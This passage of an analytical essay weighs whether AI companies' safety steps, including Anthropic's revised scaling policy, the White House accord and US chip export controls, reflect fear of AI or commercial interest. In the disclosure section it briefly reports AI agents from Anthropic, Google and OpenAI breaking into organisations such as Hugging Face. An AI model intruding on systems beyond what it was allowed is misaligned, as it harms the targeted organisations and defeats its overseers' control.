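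Protecting the weights also makes business sense, because they are the most valuable thing Anthropic owns. A thief could sell access to a copy without having paid for the training. A careful owner would therefore delay a training run to improve security for commercial reasons alone. The time spent on alignment is better evidence of concern about safety, though it pleases customers too.

Caution also helps with hiring. Amodei writes that when candidates accept an offer because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He presents this as a way to improve competitors' behavior, and it may well work. Safety practices also attract researchers every laboratory wants, so Anthropic gets back part of what it spends on them.

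Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic warned in its S-1 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can later sue a company that leaves a risk out of such a filing, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the warning whatever its executives believed.

These motives make the delays weaker evidence of fear, but they don't strengthen Sacks's case, because a company that delays its own model to avoid lawsuits gives its competitors time to catch up.

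How companies disclosed their accidents is a little more revealing. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs before announcing on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Anthropic searched for its own incidents, but it announced them just nine days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, when someone was likely to start asking about similar cases.

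### The promise Anthropic weakened

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, replacing the firm promise with published safety plans and regular risk reports. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

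A sincere company could have made this change for the reason Amodei gives against slowing down alone. OpenAI had already given itself similar freedom in April 2025, when it said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without them.

But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise and won praise for it. It changed the promise shortly before it might have had to keep it, and its revenue kept rising steeply, so going back on its word evidently did it little harm. It is reasonable to expect its newer commitments to last only as long as the company finds them sensible. These include the 14-day wait, which Amodei himself calls an experiment, and his assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

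The change is also a reason to put the rules in law, because a statute is harder to rewrite than a company policy. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit", and many people consider it the most cautious in the industry. If competition can weaken a promise there, it will do the same elsewhere. Both Amodei and Anthropic's critics say that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.

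### The White House accord

The agreement that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is even easier to leave than a company policy. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce its promises of internal controls, outside auditors and board committees.

By early December the accord had required almost nothing of the six companies. The deadlines for hiring auditors and setting up the committees had not passed, and auditors' fees are trivial for companies of this size. Two weeks before the signing, Anthropic had promised outside evaluators more access, and OpenAI had said it would match the promise. The accord was a bigger commitment for Meta and SpaceX, which had made no comparable offer. In return, all six got a friendly ceremony with a president who had been dismissing calls for regulation, and perhaps slightly less pressure on Congress to pass a law.

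A frightened company and a cynical one would both have signed the accord, though it could hurt a signatory later if an auditor finds that the company has broken its word and the public learns of it. What a company did after signing is better evidence of its motives than the signature. Two months after the accord, with its shares newly on the market, Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory testing and a power to halt Anthropic's own training runs. If it had wanted the accord as a substitute for binding rules, it would have had good reason to praise the document and ask for nothing more.

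## Chip export controls as a test case

Signing the White House accord required very little of American AI companies, and supporting chip export controls requires even less, because the controls restrict other companies. The United States stops its chipmakers from selling their best AI chips to China, which leaves the Chinese state with less computing power for weapons and surveillance. It also leaves Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which charge far less than Anthropic or OpenAI, with fewer chips to train their next models. People could support the controls because they fear the Chinese government, because they fear careless developers beyond the reach of American law, or because they want to sell more subscriptions.

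### The rules since 2022

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and restricted chip-making equipment at the same time. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said China used such chips to build advanced weapons, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. In the rule itself, BIS (2022) also cited "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of using civilian technology to modernise its armed forces.

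The officials described a fear of a foreign state's computing power. They acted nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Anthropic had nothing on sale and no Chinese developer threatened American sales of AI models. A wish to protect those sales therefore cannot explain why the controls began, though it might explain why companies later wanted to keep or tighten them.

In January 2025 the outgoing administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the controls to most of the world. Foreign buyers could get large clusters of American chips if they accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That left a gap that allowed Chinese companies to get chips through their operations abroad, according to NTD's *US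 Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and the Commerce Department took a year to close it.

The US government reversed its policy on chip sales to China more than once in 2025. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier controls. It lifted the ban in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200, for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

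BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. The agency had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips, but it would now consider each application if the exporter certified that:

- the sale would not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American buyers;
- shipments of the chip to China would total no more than half of those to American customers;
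- the buyer would keep prohibited users from getting access, and the sale would not break the rules on military use;
- an independent American laboratory would test the chips before they left the country.

Nvidia could ship at most half as many H200s to China as it had shipped to American customers. That cap makes sense if the aim is to keep China behind. The condition about delayed orders protects American companies that need chips, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The fee is the hardest part to defend on security grounds, because a chip that helps the Chinese army helps it just as much if the US government takes a quarter of the price. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in a BIS press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS had earlier restricted these sales for military reasons, and it was now giving a largely commercial reason for allowing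 them.

By 11 May, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None had shipped by that date. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. In a filing cited in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Nvidia said the Chinese government had restricted some of the sales.

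Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without importing any. A rule released on 16 November requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit in a technical unit, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule exempts computing for product and video recommendations on shopping sites and social media, an exception that officials would not have made if they simply wanted to hurt Chinese technology companies.

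Members of Congress from both parties want to go further, and hope to attach several measures to the annual defence bill. *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* (Kasanmascheff) describes three. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to support location checks, which would make smuggling harder. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making equipment, and would extend American restrictions to foreign equipment if they did not. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving certain licences. The version introduced in the House would give Congress 30 days to block such a licence by resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that an updated version would permanently ban selling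 China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

### Who gains from the controls and who loses

Nvidia has the most obvious commercial interest, which is in selling chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He argues that Chinese customers who buy American chips will depend on American technology, while a ban would force Chinese chipmakers to improve. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), written for a Senate hearing on 3 December, he also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

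Beijing's behaviour weakens the first of these arguments. By limiting purchases of H200s, the Chinese government is trying to avoid the dependence Huang predicts, and it may go on building its own industry however many chips Nvidia is allowed to offer. Huang's assurances about enforcement also look less reliable now. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that senators confronted him with his November 2025 statement that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes his answer under oath that he does now believe people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. He maintains that the company obeyed the law.

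Other companies also oppose tighter rules. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, says the bills would undermine the American technology industry, and chipmakers worry about the cost of location checks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China, warns that the MATCH Act could end the US-China trade truce and lead Beijing to restrict rare earth exports. This last objection would be valid even if every company raising it were protecting its own sales.

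Export controls benefit Anthropic, which supports them, by slowing its Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers. Its support is at least consistent. In July 2023, when Chinese models were no commercial threat to his company, Amodei told the Senate that the United States should secure the whole AI supply chain, including chip-making equipment. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly backs all three bills, and that in September it left a major trade group that was trying to soften such measures. Anthropic also took this position against the wishes of Nvidia, which had agreed to invest in it. But Anthropic risks less by annoying Nvidia than most developers would, since it also uses chips designed by Amazon and Google.

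OpenAI has wavered on export controls. In March 2025 it told the administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China, but its June 2026 proposals had only one line on export controls, which did not mention China. On 20 October Politico reported, citing unnamed congressional aides and lobbyists, that the company had stopped pushing for limits. On 12 November Bloomberg reported, also citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls.

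OpenAI's political situation changed between October and November, but its Chinese competitors and its reasons to fear AI did not. One lobbyist attributed the October silence to there being "no appetite to challenge the president", who had close ties to Huang. Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Five days later Huang admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped restricted chips reach China. Huang resigned on the day of the Bloomberg report, but Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. OpenAI also has financial reasons to stay on good terms with Nvidia, which completed a $30 billion investment in it in February and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre that OpenAI will lease. If both reports are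 right, OpenAI's public position on chips is better evidence of what it could safely say than of what it feared.

Support for controls is also strong among people who sell neither chips nor models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that the controls on chip-making equipment were crucial to America's technological lead. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, co-wrote an amendment on chip licences with a Republican. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her accusing Huang of "putting America's national security at risk" for profit.

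Any financial interest officials might have favours selling chips to China. The government takes a quarter of the price of each H200 sold there, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Nobody has shown that they did. Export controls would have powerful supporters even if Anthropic and OpenAI had never mentioned them, so it is unlikely that the companies invented the case for them. This doesn't show why the companies joined in, since a company can support a law for profit even if others wrote it on principle.

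### The charge of a conflict of interest

Tom's Hardware's November article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* raises the suspicion of commercial motives behind both export controls and calls for slower development. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told the site that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats". The companies spend enormous sums on models while cheaper ones catch up, and they need investors to believe their lead will last. He warned governments not to let them "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches China's approach to AI at King's College London, found it "very suspicious timing" that the companies called for a slowdown just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices.

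The competition she describes is real. On 16 July Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K3. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for coding websites, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, ranked fifth on a leading index in early July at about a sixth of the cost of comparable American models. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, also reports that Chinese open-weight models held four of the top five places on OpenRouter, a service developers use to send work to many models. Also in July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about such models.

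But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same week that Kimi K3 appeared, so the timing fits alarm about safety equally well. Amodei had also asked for limits on China's access to advanced chips long before Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's January 2025 breakthrough. Loke's point about timing applies better to the companies' warnings about Chinese open-weight models, which had become a commercial problem by then.

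Neither critic thinks the companies are faking. Von Thun said many of their views on safety were "very genuinely held", and Loke thinks they have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, takes the warnings seriously whoever makes them. She thinks the potential for misusing open-weight models stripped of their safeguards outweighs the benefit to security research. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), by researchers at a Brussels think tank, took a similar view of the risk a year earlier, but argued for a more careful policy than simply favouring open or closed models.

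Von Thun wants public authorities to determine what counts as safe, as under the European AI Act, and he opposes closing the market completely to Chinese AI. Someone who fully believed Amodei's warnings could accept both positions.

### What the controls have done

According to estimates collected in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028. Huawei's output could still grow while this figure falls, because Nvidia is growing quickly, and Huawei plans much better chips by 2030. Still, the controls on equipment and memory seem to be holding Huawei back, and there is little sign so far of the strong Chinese competitor that Huang says a ban would create.

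Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including from chips made in China. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Export controls are only one cause of this gap, since American companies also have far more money to spend on chips.

Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The true figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. That would be 18 to 55 per cent of the total, if other sources supplied the roughly 1.3 million that the median estimate implies. Trade records also suggest that the amount is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving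 from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

The controls have done much less to keep Chinese models behind. In September the software organisation Mozilla put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese, at just over four months. American buyers have had about seven times as much new compute as Chinese buyers, which has given American developers a lead of a few months. The shortage of compute may even have helped make Chinese models cheap. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that many Chinese developers concentrate on models that need little computing power.

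These results look fairly good if the aim is to limit how much AI the Chinese state can use, since fewer chips mean fewer AI workers even if Beijing takes over private ones. They are worse for keeping dangerous models away from careless users, because a model four months behind the frontier may be nearly as dangerous, and anyone can download it.

The controls give American AI companies only partial commercial protection. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but revenue is a poor measure of the harm that free models do to companies that charge. If an American bank runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, Moonshot may earn nothing and Anthropic still loses a customer. Chip controls cannot prevent this, because the bank's chips are American. They protect Anthropic mainly by slowing the training of the next Chinese model and by leaving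 Chinese companies with too few chips to serve many foreign customers themselves.

Export controls also matter to the case for slowing down because the American lead is short. OpenAI argues that an American advantage in chips gives developers room to pace their work and governments time to improve oversight. Suppose the lead is 120 days and Congress makes American companies wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next. If Chinese developers do not wait, American companies lose three quarters of their lead. Someone who sincerely wanted the waiting period would therefore want chip controls to lengthen the lead first. So would a company that was about to accept the waiting period and did not want a foreign competitor to benefit from it.

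### Details that separate the motives

Calls to ban Chinese models in the United States are better evidence of motive than support for chip controls is. Forbidding a bank to use Kimi K3, a Chinese model, would send it back to an American supplier without reducing the Chinese army's supply of chips. It would also do little to stop criminals, who would download the model anyway. There are security reasons to ban these models from government computers, where officials might worry about hidden flaws, but extending the ban to ordinary businesses mostly protects American sellers.

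OpenAI came close to asking for such a ban. In its March 2025 submission supporting export controls, it called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and urged the government to consider bans on Chinese models that created security risks. After TechCrunch reported this, the company said it did not want to restrict people from using models like DeepSeek's. It wanted to let more countries buy American chips if their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology. That would have helped American developers in the markets where Chinese ones hoped to grow. None of the three chip bills that Anthropic backs would stop an American company from downloading a Chinese model, so its support for them is weaker evidence of a commercial aim.

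Even a broad ban need not have a commercial motive. Senator Josh Hawley, who does not sell AI models, introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have prohibited imports of Chinese AI. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to copy any tighter American restrictions on Chinese AI. It argues that some American measures may help OpenAI and Anthropic "jockey for position" while doing little to govern what the technology can do.

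Views on chip sales to allies also help distinguish the two motives. Someone worried about China should want trusted allies to have plenty of chips, while a company worried about competition might prefer that French or Japanese developers had few. Amodei's wish for free sharing among democracies fits the fear of a hostile state. Anthropic took a more mixed position in its April 2025 comments on the AI Diffusion Rule. It wanted to let countries in the rule's middle group, such as Poland and Switzerland, buy more chips if they met strict security standards. But it also wanted to lower the number that buyers there could get without a licence, then about 1,700 H100s, because smugglers could split a large order into small ones. The smuggling estimates make this a reasonable worry, though the change would also have burdened small foreign developers.

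A commercial advantage is easier to see in the government's own rule of November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling, but it exempts recipients with American headquarters if the seller reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore receive these chips in Malaysia without the licence a Japanese competitor would need. Officials could defend this by saying that American companies are easier to punish. They could also have exempted companies from close allies on the same reporting terms.

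People who want only to beat China would be expected to oppose limits on themselves. OpenAI's position in March 2025 fits this well, since it asked for strict controls on China and relief from state AI laws at home. By autumn 2026 it was backing independent audits of its own models under a bill in Congress, although CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that it did not endorse the whole bill. Anthropic also wants limits at home, and Amodei combines "holding the line on export controls" with cooperation with China on safety, which a company that wanted only to weaken Chinese rivals would have no reason to seek.

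Anthropic also restricted its own sales in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. It later said that cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The company also had a commercial reason for the restriction, because those customers might have trained competing models on Claude's answers. But the restriction was certain to reduce revenue and might not prevent such copying, since a determined imitator could use false accounts.

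Fear of American state power is least evident in Anthropic's position on chips. The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's models in June, yet the company still supports bills that would extend that law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress some control over the department, but mainly when officials want to approve a sale to China. It would not protect a company whose exports the department had decided to block.
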